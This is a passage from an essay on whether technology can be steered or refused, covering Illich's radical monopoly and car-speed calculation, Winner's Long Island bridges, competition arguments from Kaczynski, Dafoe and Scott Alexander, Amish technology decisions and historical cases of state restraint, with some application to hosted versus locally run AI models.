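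Sometimes the law requires people to use a service that has replaced what they once did for themselves. A generation before Illich wrote, Mexican families handled a death themselves, except for digging the grave and blessing the body. In the 1960s funeral homes gained control of the new cemeteries and sold packages that included a casket and embalming. By 1973 legislators were starting to require families to use an undertaker.

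Illich also explains why radical monopolies are hard to end. Many people dislike traffic but keep driving, because one car more or less makes no visible difference. When consumers successfully campaign for safer cars, people trust and depend on cars more. Most communities notice the monopoly only after they have built the roads.

### The car that travels at five miles an hour

To illustrate his argument, Illich calculated that the model American man devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including time spent sitting in it, parking it, looking for it, and working to pay for the vehicle, fuel, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. He covers 7,500 miles in that time, so his real speed is about 4.7 miles an hour, roughly what people in countries without a transport industry manage on foot.

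Illich did not show how he reached 1,600 hours, and the figure looks too high even for 1973. Driving 7,500 miles at 25 miles an hour takes 300 hours, and parking and idling might take another 100. The man would have to spend the remaining 1,200 hours earning money for the car. At the time the average American production worker earned about $4 an hour, or about $4,800 for 1,200 hours. A new car cost about $4,000, so that would have covered a new one every year, plus about $800 for fuel.

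The calculation gives a different result today. The American Automobile Association estimates that in the mid-2020s a new car driven 15,000 miles a year costs about $12,000 a year, including fuel, insurance, finance and lost value. An average employee keeps roughly $28 an hour after tax, and a low-paid one perhaps $13. The table assumes an average driving speed of 30 miles an hour and allows 50 hours for parking and errands.

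| | Illich's model American, 1973 | Average earner, mid-2020s | Low-paid worker, mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 7,500 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Hours driving | not given | 500 | 500 |
| Hours parking and on errands | not given | 50 | 50 |
| Hours earning the cost | not given | 430 | 920 |
| Total hours | 1,600 | 980 | 1,470 |
| Miles an hour | 4.7 | 15 | 10 |

The average earner's real speed is now about three times Illich's figure, and faster than most people cycle. The low-paid worker with the same new car goes no faster than a bicycle, though an older car at half the cost would raise that to about 15 miles per hour. People who drive fewer miles have a lower real speed, because their insurance and depreciation hardly fall. Illich's exact number does not hold, but he was right that a car's real speed is far below its speedometer reading and depends heavily on the driver's wage.

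Illich acknowledged that he had left out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages. He also left out passengers, whose travel adds almost no time to the driver's total, and the deaths, noise and pollution that drivers impose on other people. Most importantly, he left out the purpose of the trips. Walking 7,500 miles at three miles an hour would take 2,500 hours, so even on Illich's figures driving that distance takes less time than walking it.

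Illich would answer that without cars nobody would need to go so far. He reported that people in countries without a transport industry spend 3 to 8 percent of their time getting about, compared with 28 percent for Americans. If he meant waking time, 3 to 8 percent comes to between 175 and 470 hours a year, or roughly 500 to 1,400 miles on foot. The main disagreement is about the other 6,000 miles or more. A calculation of average speed can't distinguish miles that are a gain, because they take someone to a better job or to visit a sister, from miles that are a loss, such as the five someone drives for milk because the corner shop has closed.

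The calculation may be more useful to individuals than to nations. A contributor to Resilience did it in the mid-1980s and realized how much time going without a car saved.

Illich also wrote that once some public vehicle went faster than 15 miles an hour, equity declined and people became short of time. He gave little evidence beyond what he called "our limited information", and the Netherlands is a counterexample. Dutch trains run at well over 80 miles an hour and most households own a car, but people still make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, because towns built separate paths and kept shops close to homes. Radical monopoly is real, but it seems to depend on street layout at least as much as on vehicle speed.

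Illich's tests give a mixed result for AI. A model in a data centre is easier to use than a copy run at home, which requires an expensive computer and some skill. In this it resembles the telephone, which Illich approved of even though a central company has to run the network. But unlike a telephone company, which does not decide what callers say to each other, the company that runs an AI model can decide which questions it will answer and can change those decisions overnight. The home copy is better for anyone who wants to choose what the model is used for.

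Radical monopoly is a different problem, which running the model at home does not solve. Suppose employers come to expect job applications so long and polished that few people can write one unaided. An applicant who prefers to write alone will lose, whether competitors run the model in a data centre or on their own machines. Owning the model would be like owning a car in Los Angeles, where car owners don't depend on the bus company but still have to drive.

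### Winner on ends that follow means

Illich complained that people come to want whatever institutions can produce. Winner called this "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). People adjust their goals to fit the means they already have, though they usually suppose that they choose a goal first and then look for the means.

Winner described several ways this happens in large organizations. Managers may control the market they are supposed to serve, or influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them. They may cultivate the demand they then meet, look for a mission to match their equipment, or discover a crisis that justifies expansion. NASA was in something like this position after the Moon landings, when it had rockets, factories and thousands of engineers but had already achieved the purpose it had assembled them for.

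A change of purpose is not always a bad sign. Thomas Edison expected people to use his phonograph mainly for dictation, but customers changed its purpose because they preferred to listen to music. An agency that looks for new work to keep its factories open, by contrast, makes the change for its own benefit. Applying Winner's idea therefore requires finding out who changed the goal and who benefited. This is often possible because organizations tend to write their goals down.

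### The Long Island bridges

In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", Winner made two claims. The first is that people can design or arrange a technology to settle a dispute or gain an advantage, even though a different design would have worked as well. The second is that some technologies require a particular form of rule, or at least fit it much better than any other, however people design them. Opponents of a bad design can demand a better one, but if the technology itself requires a form of rule they object to, they have to accept that rule or do without the technology.

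Winner's best-known example of a political design is the roughly 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the New York official Robert Moses began building in the 1920s. In Winner's account, Moses made them too low for buses because he wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach.

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed decades later how low they were and measured eleven feet at the kerb, where he would have expected fourteen. Koppelman could confirm the height of the bridges but could only guess at the motive.

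Joerges also objected that American parkways in general excluded buses and lorries, so Moses was following normal practice, and that higher bridges would have cost much more. He added that Long Island had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads, so black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes. Jones Beach stayed white anyway, which suggests that something other than the bridges kept them away.

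This refutes the claim that the bridges segregated the beach, but it is less persuasive about what Moses intended. A later official could quickly repeal a ban on buses but would have to rebuild 200 bridges before buses could get through, so a man who wanted the ban to last had good reason to build low. In a footnote pointing to Caro, Joerges asks whether Moses later enjoyed the thought that his bridges might keep public transport out for decades after his death, but he does not answer. It is harder to say whether Moses disliked the buses or their passengers. He vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, but in 1951 he complained to the mayor that high fares were driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead.

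People still tell the story despite the criticism. The Canadian Centre for Architecture's *Talking About Devious Design* notes that historians of American planning reject it but that scholars often cite it as a parable. Winner repeated it in *A Baleia e o Reator*, a preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, relying on Koppelman's account. He also wrote that the bridges were over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built alongside the parkways. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) denied that he had set out to disprove Winner.

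More generally, Joerges thought that the power of a building or a bridge comes from the rules about who may use it, and only rarely, and in trivial ways, from its shape. That goes too far, because a bus twelve feet tall can't pass under a bridge with eleven feet of clearance, whoever has authority over the road.

### Tomatoes and reactors

The mechanical tomato harvester is better evidence for Winner, partly because the case doesn't depend on anyone having intended harm. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. The machine cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, and plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. But each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. By Winner's figures, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about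 600 in 1973, although the state produced more tomatoes. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Winner argued that the work of scientists, growers and the university had for years favoured people who already had money, though he did not think that anyone had plotted against small farmers. In a passage that Joerges quotes, he wrote that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". Congress also contributed to the change when it let the Bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican workers to pick the crop, expire at the end of 1964. Growers then bought harvesters very quickly. If the university had developed a small, cheap harvester, more farms might have survived, but the pickers would probably have lost their jobs anyway.

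Winner used energy to illustrate his claim that some technologies require a particular form of rule. The atomic bomb is the clearest case, because any state that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it. Civilian nuclear power is a less clear case, but Winner took seriously the warning that a country that recycled plutonium as fuel would have to guard against theft by watching its workers and perhaps its citizens, and might give up some civil liberties to do so. Solar panels do not carry this danger, and their advocates thought them better suited to a democratic society, though they did not argue that solar power required democracy.

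Joerges reads Winner as saying that a country cannot have nuclear plants and remain democratic. If Winner meant that, he was wrong. France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and recycles plutonium, and it still holds free elections. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in two referendums, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 under a law passed by its parliament. Joerges also points out that Winner distinguishes between a technology that requires a form of rule only inside the plant and one that requires it in society outside. With this distinction, much of Winner's argument still holds. A reactor needs armed guards, background checks and operators who follow procedures exactly. These requirements limit the freedom of the people who work there, but the rest of the country can live much as before.

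Solar power has turned out to be flexible too. It allows people to produce their own energy but does not ensure that they will. A family can put panels on its roof, and a utility can cover a square mile of desert with the same kind of panels and sell the electricity through the grid. Chinese factories make most of the world's panels, whoever installs them.

Of the three rules, Winner's distinction is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of AI model, because it separates what someone chose from what nobody can avoid. A company that runs a model in a data centre can choose whether to record users' questions, and customers or legislators can press it not to. But somebody must run the data centre, and that person will always be able to cut users off. Nobody has that power over someone who runs a copy at home. But the developer still determined, during training, much of what the model knows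 and how it tends to answer, and most users will never change those things.

A harmless model at home fits a free society very well, but the plutonium argument can count against a dangerous one. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, a company hosting it could refuse to answer and close the account. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them or switch off every copy, though owners can switch off their own. A government determined to prevent misuse might then have to search people's homes and inspect their computers.

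## Competition as the force that drives technology

Mumford, Illich and Winner hoped that communities could recognize and choose technologies that left people in charge. That hope is much weaker if a neighbour who chooses differently can then take the community's customers or land. Ellul had noticed that a country which refuses an efficient method may lose to one that adopts it, but he did little to develop the point. Later writers made it their main argument. In their view, technology seems to develop by itself because those who adopt a powerful technology outcompete those who do not, regardless of what anyone wants. This is a strong explanation for autonomous technology because it does not require technique to have a will of its own.

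### Kaczynski's propositions

Theodore Kaczynski worked out the most detailed version of the argument that competition drives technology while in prison. His essay *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) became the second chapter of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). He admits there that he cannot prove his propositions and that reasonable people may disagree with them.

Kaczynski defines a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation. It may do this by growing larger or more powerful, or by producing new systems that resemble it. Examples include wolf packs, corporations, nations, churches and subcultures. Their members need not intend to propagate the system, just as plants compete for light without meaning to. He says he is not praising the winners, unlike the Social Darwinists, who thought rich businessmen had proved themselves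 better people.

He starts from a statement that he concedes is a tautology: the systems best suited to survive tend to survive. He then adds seven propositions, which in shortened form are:

1. In a rich enough environment, self-propagating systems arise and evolve ever subtler ways of surviving.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.
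3. Systems that form part of a larger system come to depend on it and on its present conditions.
4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
5. Some human groups expand to roughly that limit.
6. Now that transport and communication are fast everywhere, some groups operate across the whole world.
7. Power therefore collects in a fairly small number of global systems.

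Kaczynski illustrates the second proposition with rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land can grow more food, feed more people and raise a larger army. One that spares its trees for future generations loses to its neighbours. Soon only reckless kingdoms remain, and when the forest is gone they all collapse. The rulers may know what is coming, but a system has to survive the next five years before it can benefit from being well prepared for the next two hundred.

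The third proposition explains why the collapse would be so complete. Most modern companies could not survive the end of industrial society, just as domestic sheep do well under human protection but would soon die without it. A company that spends money preparing for such an event falls behind competitors that don't.

Kaczynski concludes that a few global systems with modern technology will compete until they wreck the conditions they depend on. People elsewhere carry on when a small kingdom collapses, but in a closely connected world a breakdown in one place can spread everywhere else, leaving nobody outside to start again.

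He has trouble finding a clear historical example. He suggests that something similar, though more complicated, probably contributed to the collapse of the Classic Maya, but he grants that the causes are open to dispute. He has better evidence for the milder claim that competition limits people's choices. In the 1830s, Massachusetts textile manufacturers provided good housing and working conditions by the standards of the time. In the 1840s, mills in different regions began to compete in a national market, and because even a kind owner could not set the price of cloth, the manufacturers cut wages and lengthened hours.

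### Dafoe's conditions

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a similar mechanism in 2015. He observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, and he tried to separate the claims that the label lumps together. Some are about how strongly technology shapes society, and others are about how far it develops independently of what people want. The first kind can be true without the second. For example, low bridges over a parkway keep buses off it even if an official chose their height for that purpose.

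Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. For example, women cyclists and athletic young men could influence the bicycle's design in different ways over twenty years, but countries with very different religions and constitutions all built railways, steelworks and power grids over two centuries.

Dafoe explained the large-scale pattern with what he called military–economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition keeps societies on a narrow range of paths. He treated it as a special case of a broader theory of selection among technologies and the institutions that go with them. Outcomes vary much less when survival depends on winning wars and markets than when it depends on users' tastes, as it did for bicycle designs.

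Competition forces a society to adopt a technology only when the technology brings a real military or economic advantage and a rival is close enough to exploit it. Japan had little to fear from Western powers until American warships arrived in 1853. Many of the men who took power in 1868 had campaigned to expel the foreigners, but within a generation they had built railways, arsenals and a Western-style army because they thought Japan would otherwise lose its independence.

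Japan's leaders changed course before any invader replaced them. In Kaczynski's account, kingdoms change because the cautious ones die out. Dafoe's account also allows for societies to change because their rulers look at neighbouring societies and become afraid.

### Moloch

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the same process in different terms in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He borrowed the name of an ancient god from a poem by Allen Ginsberg as a deliberately fanciful answer to the question of who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. His technical term is a "multipolar trap", in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Once all of them have done so, they lose the edge and do not recover what they sacrificed.

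In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up, the rats that give up art to look for food leave more offspring, and eventually none make art. An observer who could direct all the rats would tell them to have fewer offspring, but a rat that does so alone leaves more room for the offspring of others.

Alexander also explains why life is not already that bad. Resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have limits, and people can coordinate. Competition also often rewards giving people what they want. A coffee grower in Ethiopia will have no customers if the coffee is too bad and no pickers if the wages are too low. Alexander fears that technology will weaken these protections. The grower might, for example, find a cheap pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge, or replace the pickers with a robot.

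His conclusion differs from Kaczynski's. The rats lose their art, but they are still alive and the island still feeds them. A race to the bottom can end in a miserable but durable state, so Kaczynski needs a further reason to think that it ends in death.

### A game for two kingdoms

A small game shows when refusing a technology is unstable. Two kingdoms share a river, and each decides whether to adopt a new way of clearing its forested hillsides. A year with the forests intact is worth 6 to each kingdom. A kingdom that clears its forests gains extra grain worth 1, but its clearing also causes floods that do damage worth 2 to each kingdom. If only one clears, its larger army seizes land worth 3 from the other.

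| | Second kingdom refuses | Second kingdom clears |
|---|---|---|
| First kingdom refuses | 6 for each | 1 for the first, 8 for the second |
| First kingdom clears | 8 for the first, 1 for the second | 3 for each |

If its neighbour refuses, a kingdom gets 8 by clearing and 6 by refusing. If its neighbour clears, it gets 3 by clearing and 1 by refusing. Clearing is better either way, so both clear and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

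Now suppose that the kingdoms cannot seize each other's land. If its neighbour refuses to clear, a kingdom gets 5 by clearing and 6 by refusing. If its neighbour clears, it gets 3 by clearing and 4 by refusing. Both kingdoms therefore refuse without any treaty. The extra grain is worth less than the flood damage, so only the military advantage made clearing attractive. This fits Dafoe's emphasis on rivalry, and it means that a harmful technology does not spread merely because it exists.

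Seizing land can also become the worse choice if others notice and respond. Suppose that neighbouring states cut off trade worth 4 to any kingdom they catch clearing. If they catch one offender in four, the expected penalty is 1, and a kingdom that clears alone still gets 7, more than the 6 it would get by refusing. If they catch three in four, the expected penalty is 3 and clearing yields 5, so refusing is better. The two choices are equal if they catch one in two.

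The kingdoms may be able to manage without outside help if they face each other year after year. Suppose each refuses to clear until the other does, and then clears every year after that. A kingdom that cheats gets 8 in the first year and 3 in every later year, instead of a steady 6. It gains nothing by cheating if it values each year's result at least 40 percent as much as the previous year's. But if the neighbour takes five years to notice, the cheat gets 8 in each of those years, and the required figure rises to about 83 percent. If the cheat can conquer its neighbour within those five years, the neighbour can never punish it and the arrangement fails.

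A little goodwill is enough to prevent this kind of competition only when there is little to gain by competing. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish, and that the outlook would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. If that means giving a neighbour's welfare 5 percent of the weight of one's own, these kingdoms would still clear their trees. Each would value refusing together at 6.3 and clearing alone at 8.05. They would need to give each other's welfare a weight of 40 percent before they left the trees standing.

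Punishment does not always improve matters. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Every citizen hates the rule, but it lasts because each expects the others to enforce it. The same reliable enforcement that can protect a forest can also keep people using a technology that none of them wants.

### Can selection work on a few large states?

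Natural selection works best on large populations whose members differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Companies fit this description fairly well. About half of new American businesses close within five years, and other companies copy the successful ones.

Kaczynski acknowledges that his argument from natural selection applies poorly to states, since there are only about 200 and they seldom appear or disappear. He uses this to explain why governments are less efficient than private companies. He also expects there to be dozens, or possibly hundreds, of serious contenders for world power, and thinks that selection among so few is poor at making them fit to survive.

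A good objection to Kaczynski's argument is that the cells of a mammal reproduce themselves yet work together without an outside enemy to unite them, so perhaps the world could be organized in the same way. Kaczynski replies that mammals' bodies evolved through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error among millions of individuals. The world has few global systems, and a handful of serious failures could bring them all down.

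This is a strong reply, but it weakens the rest of his case. If selection among states is too slow to produce far-sighted ones, it may also be too slow to eliminate the far-sighted ones that already exist. Kaczynski could answer that today's states inherited their habits from centuries in which conquest was common. Perhaps they did, but conquest has rarely wiped out a recognized state since 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition drove it out within seven months. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent.

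Dafoe's version works better when there are few competitors, because frightened governments can imitate their rivals even if no one is conquered. But a government that can foresee defeat can also foresee a disaster that would hurt both sides, and can negotiate to avoid it. Relying more on foresight therefore makes the theory's conclusion less inevitable.

### Whether cooperation can win

Selection can also favour cooperation. Kaczynski says that bands of hunters did best when their members helped one another, and that no system could have become global if its strongest parts had not limited their conflicts. But people often cooperate to beat somebody else. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) argues that over the long run selection has favoured larger groups that exploit their surroundings more heavily. On this account, cooperation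 within groups helped to cause the environmental crisis.

Protecting the whole biosphere would probably require global laws and technical systems. Selection between groups cannot easily produce these, because there is only one Earth and no population of competing planets for selection to act on. *Evolution and sustainability* (2024) discusses this as the "one planet problem" and considers collective learning as a possible solution. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) likewise treats people's decisions as a force in evolution and calls for deliberate reform of institutions.

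Kaczynski thinks deliberate reform on this scale is hopeless, because no one can steer a complex society. He is persuasive about dictators, who still have to keep generals, officials and suppliers on their side. He notes that Stalin crippled his own army when he purged its officers, while Hitler left most of his in place and survived their plots largely by luck. These examples count against Alexander's suggestion that an absolute monarch, who has already beaten every rival, would be free of competitive pressure.

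Limiting one dangerous activity by treaty requires far less of people than steering a society. Kaczynski admits that the agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was a clear success. He explains that these chemicals, unlike fossil fuels, had little economic importance and could be replaced. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that restraint depends on how much it costs, which can change.

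He also argues that even a worldwide agreement to end destructive competition would not last. The world would still be complex and interconnected, so local failures could spread. Without an outside enemy, the parties would split into factions. New groups, such as terrorists and drug cartels, would learn to evade the authorities and eventually grow strong enough to challenge them. The risk of spreading failures is real, and peace alone would not remove it. The other two predictions are less certain. Factions in a stable country mostly fight through elections and lawsuits, and criminals can evade the police for generations without growing strong enough to challenge the state.

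### Why self-destruction does not follow

Short-term advantage and long-term care sometimes coincide. In 1669, while France was building a navy to rival those of the English and the Dutch, Louis XIV's minister Colbert put the country's forests under strict rules, partly to secure oak for warships, though some of the trees would take a century to mature. Rivalry thus led France to protect its trees, the opposite of its effect in Kaczynski's forest example. Drug companies similarly spend ten years or more on a medicine before they can sell it, because investors will wait for a large enough profit.

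The timing of the harm also makes Kaczynski's second proposition fit the failure to cut emissions much better than the failure to abolish nuclear weapons, though he treats both as the same kind of evidence. A country that launches a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival may suffer the consequences within an hour, so even a ruler who cares only about next week has a reason to hold back. Carbon dioxide does much of its damage decades later and mostly to other people.

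Kaczynski's argument that competition will ruin the planet also relies on the claim that the technological system always expands to use all the energy it can get. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its economy had grown by more than half. This is partly because Americans import goods that other countries use energy to make. World energy use rose by about half over the same period, so the claim is roughly right about the world so far, but not every competitor has to keep using more energy.

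He predicts that even solar power will spread until panels cover all the land not used for crops. At typical yields, solar farms covering an area about the size of Germany, or roughly 0.25 percent of all land, could generate all the electricity the world now uses. If demand grew by 3 percent a year, panels of today's efficiency would take about two centuries to cover the rest. Such growth would be ruinous, but competition does not guarantee that it will continue that long.

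Kaczynski adds that self-destruction would explain why astronomers have found no radio signals from other civilizations. The lack of signals does little to support him, because it would be equally expected if such civilizations were rare or very far away.

The most awkward case for Kaczynski is Tikopia, a Pacific island of 1.8 square miles with about 1,300 people, which he discusses in an appendix. The settlers devastated the island's ecology in their first 800 years. They then changed how they produced food and lived there for another 2,000 years without an economic collapse, despite at least two wars that exterminated whole clans. Kaczynski says that Tikopia does not refute him, because its people fought with bows and arrows and their society was neither very complex nor tightly connected. This distinction is fair, but the islanders did compete, sometimes to the death, and their society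 survived. If competition is fatal only when technology is powerful and societies are closely connected, then his prediction depends on how far failures spread through a connected world, which no principle of selection can establish.

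## Whether a useful technology can be refused

Kaczynski and Ellul both imply that people who refuse a useful technology will eventually give in or lose out to those who accept it. The Amish, an obvious test of this claim, have refused cars and mains electricity for about a century, and their population grows every year.

### How the Amish decide

The Amish are Christians whose churches go back to the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe. Most live in rural Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. They have no central authority. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own Ordnung, a set of rules that members almost never write down. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that members review it twice a year, before communion.

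Amish people usually try a device before the church rules on it. A builder may use a new tool for months or years before the district accepts it or asks him to stop. The sociologist Donald Kraybill told Michigan Public (2013) that the process starts with ordinary members and that leaders make the final decision. Nolt gives members a larger role. In his account, every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, and a bishop can affect only the pace of change, for instance by delaying a vote. Practice probably varies, since the roughly 40 Amish affiliations often reach different conclusions.

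Amish writers judge a device mainly by what it will do to the community. They accept that a car is harmless in itself, but they expect a family that owns one to scatter. They object to mains electricity because a house with a socket in every room is ready for any appliance. They would rather decide first whether they want a refrigerator and then find a way to run it, often on propane.

According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013), the Amish reject televisions, radios and personal computers outright but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment. Some keep a tractor at the barn but do not take it into the field. Many hire drivers but will not own a car. Nolt says this is consistent, because someone who has to ask for a lift still depends on other people. Other rules have more to do with identity and humility. Peaceful Societies, a website about nonviolent communities,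 mentions districts that forbid buttons because they are seen as a sign of pride.

Ellul thought nobody could keep refusing a useful technology. Amish farmers who plough with horses know that a tractor is faster, but they judge it by another standard, and their neighbours support them.

The Amish have also reversed a decision to adopt a technology, which Ellul, in his first law of self-augmentation, said a civilization cannot do. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. They disconnected the telephones in 1910 after gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels. Families later put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, which kept the telephone available for emergencies and business but made it inconvenient for chatting.

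Mobile phones have been harder to control. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites that had no landline. Nolt thinks most churches would gradually have accepted mobile phones if they had remained simple telephones, but smartphones gave members access to the internet, which the churches had already banned. Some districts had their members exchange mobile phones for a bulky cordless set that carries only voice calls.

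In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes another solution, the "black-box phone", which plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed a way to communicate, but the ministers worried about pornography and private messages. The phone is awkward to carry, the whole crew shares it, and everyone can hear the conversation.

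Members do not always follow the rules. In *Amish Workarounds*, Ems (2014) describes repeatedly meeting people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. She does not regard them as hypocrites, because they had usually discussed it with their families and churches. That may be true, but a rule that many members break is unlikely to last. Disagreements can also split a church. Ems recounts from earlier research that a conservative bishop lost his position in a 1980s dispute over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana, and a small group left for Michigan.

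### Growth and dependence

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017. At least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as young adults, and very few outsiders do.

Much of this growth comes from high birth rates, since Amish families have five or more children on average. If five children per couple survive and marry, the population can hold steady even when only two of them, or 40 percent, stay. The growth is therefore not proof that most young people like the Amish way of life. The 85 percent figure is better evidence, because the Amish shun people who leave after baptism but not those who never join. But the choice is less free than that figure suggests, because Amish children normally leave school after the eighth grade, which limits the jobs they could get elsewhere.

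Critics object that the Amish can refuse technology only because other people accept it. The Amish hire drivers and buy batteries from factories. Members of the very conservative Swartzentruber group in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. Many Amish now earn their living from businesses rather than farms, and their customers expect quick replies. Ems met a furniture maker whose customers had moved their orders online. The furniture maker uses a service that turns their emails into faxes.

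This objection is correct, but it only shows that the Amish could not live as they do if everyone else did the same. Most communities depend on others for something, and the Amish have never aimed for complete self-sufficiency. A more serious limitation is that the American state defends them. Amish carpenters can lose customers to competitors, but Lancaster's farmers do not risk invasion by ploughing with horses. A country that refuses a technology may not have that protection.

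### Four cases of restraint by states

Writers who think that states can refuse technologies often cite supersonic airliners, human reproductive cloning, biological weapons and Japan's treatment of guns. The table gives a rough comparison.

| | What states gave up | Advantage forgone | Was cheating visible? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Nearly all use against people, but not the guns | Small while the country was at peace | Mostly, through village registers | About two centuries, until the mid-1800s |
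| Supersonic airliners | Flights over land in the United States | Several hours on a long trip, at high cost | Yes, everyone below hears the boom | From 1973; the president ordered the ban's repeal in 2025 |
| Reproductive cloning | Births of cloned children | Small | Hardly | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling | Small for nuclear powers | No | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start |

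Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the Japanese case famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He wrote that the Japanese had adopted firearms in the sixteenth century and then gone back to the sword for more than 200 years. He took this as proof that people can control technology, according to *a giant step back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine.

Japanese historians have rejected the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarizes their evidence that villagers kept large numbers of guns, mostly to hunt and to protect crops from animals. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

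The Japanese kept guns but largely stopped shooting at each other. Villagers registered their guns with the domain and decided among themselves who could have one. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, even during protests. Gun production did fall steeply. In Sakai, a centre of gunmaking, output dropped by at least four-fifths between the 1650s and the 1690s, partly because the government restricted sales and there was little fighting.

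Japan's record is still impressive, but the country controlled guns rather than refusing them altogether. The controls also lasted under unusual conditions. After the government suppressed a large rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war at home or abroad for two centuries, so falling behind in weapons did it very little harm until the American warships came in 1853.

Supersonic airliners are a weak example for a different reason. Regulation and poor economics reinforced each other. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the government banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The Anglo-French Concorde still flew from 1976 to 2003, though the ban removed some of its best routes. It cut the trip from London to New York from about seven hours to three and a half, but it carried only about 100 passengers and used a lot of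 fuel, and airlines ordered very few. In June 2025, when several companies were again developing supersonic aircraft, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban.

Human cloning looks more like a real refusal. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then banned the cloning of babies. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, so a human clone is probably within reach. But making Dolly took 277 attempts. A doctor who tried this with people would have to accept many miscarriages and perhaps sick children, and most couples who want a baby have better options. A clone looks like any other child, so a secret attempt could succeed unnoticed. The restraint seems to have lasted mainly because few people want to clone a baby.

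In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that posed as a civilian drug company. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

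The Soviet case shows that a treaty without inspections may not stop a determined government, and that one side can keep its word while the other cheats. American officials suspected a violation long before 1989 but did not restart their own programme. Cheating gave the Soviet Union very little that it could use, because biological weapons are slow and can infect the country that uses them, and both sides already had thousands of nuclear warheads. The game of the two kingdoms is different because a cheat gained enough land there to make restraint foolish.

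In all four cases, restraint required fairly little sacrifice. Nuclear weapons are a better challenge to the competition argument because they offer a large military advantage. Their history shows that states can give up a powerful weapon if they think they will be safe without it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many of those states had American protection, but Sweden, which was not in an alliance, gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990.

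### The trouble with lists of restraint

Maas lists many other cases, including radiological weapons, weather warfare and nuclear-powered aircraft. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives a similar list and argues that restraint is common. One of her examples is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s.

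These lists show that technologies are not always inevitable, but they do not show how often people manage to refuse a tempting one. Estimating that would require a list of all the technologies that were both dangerous and tempting at a certain date, including those people went on to build. Grace and Maas started instead from cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes a similar method, in which researchers brainstorm possible cases and choose a promising one to study.

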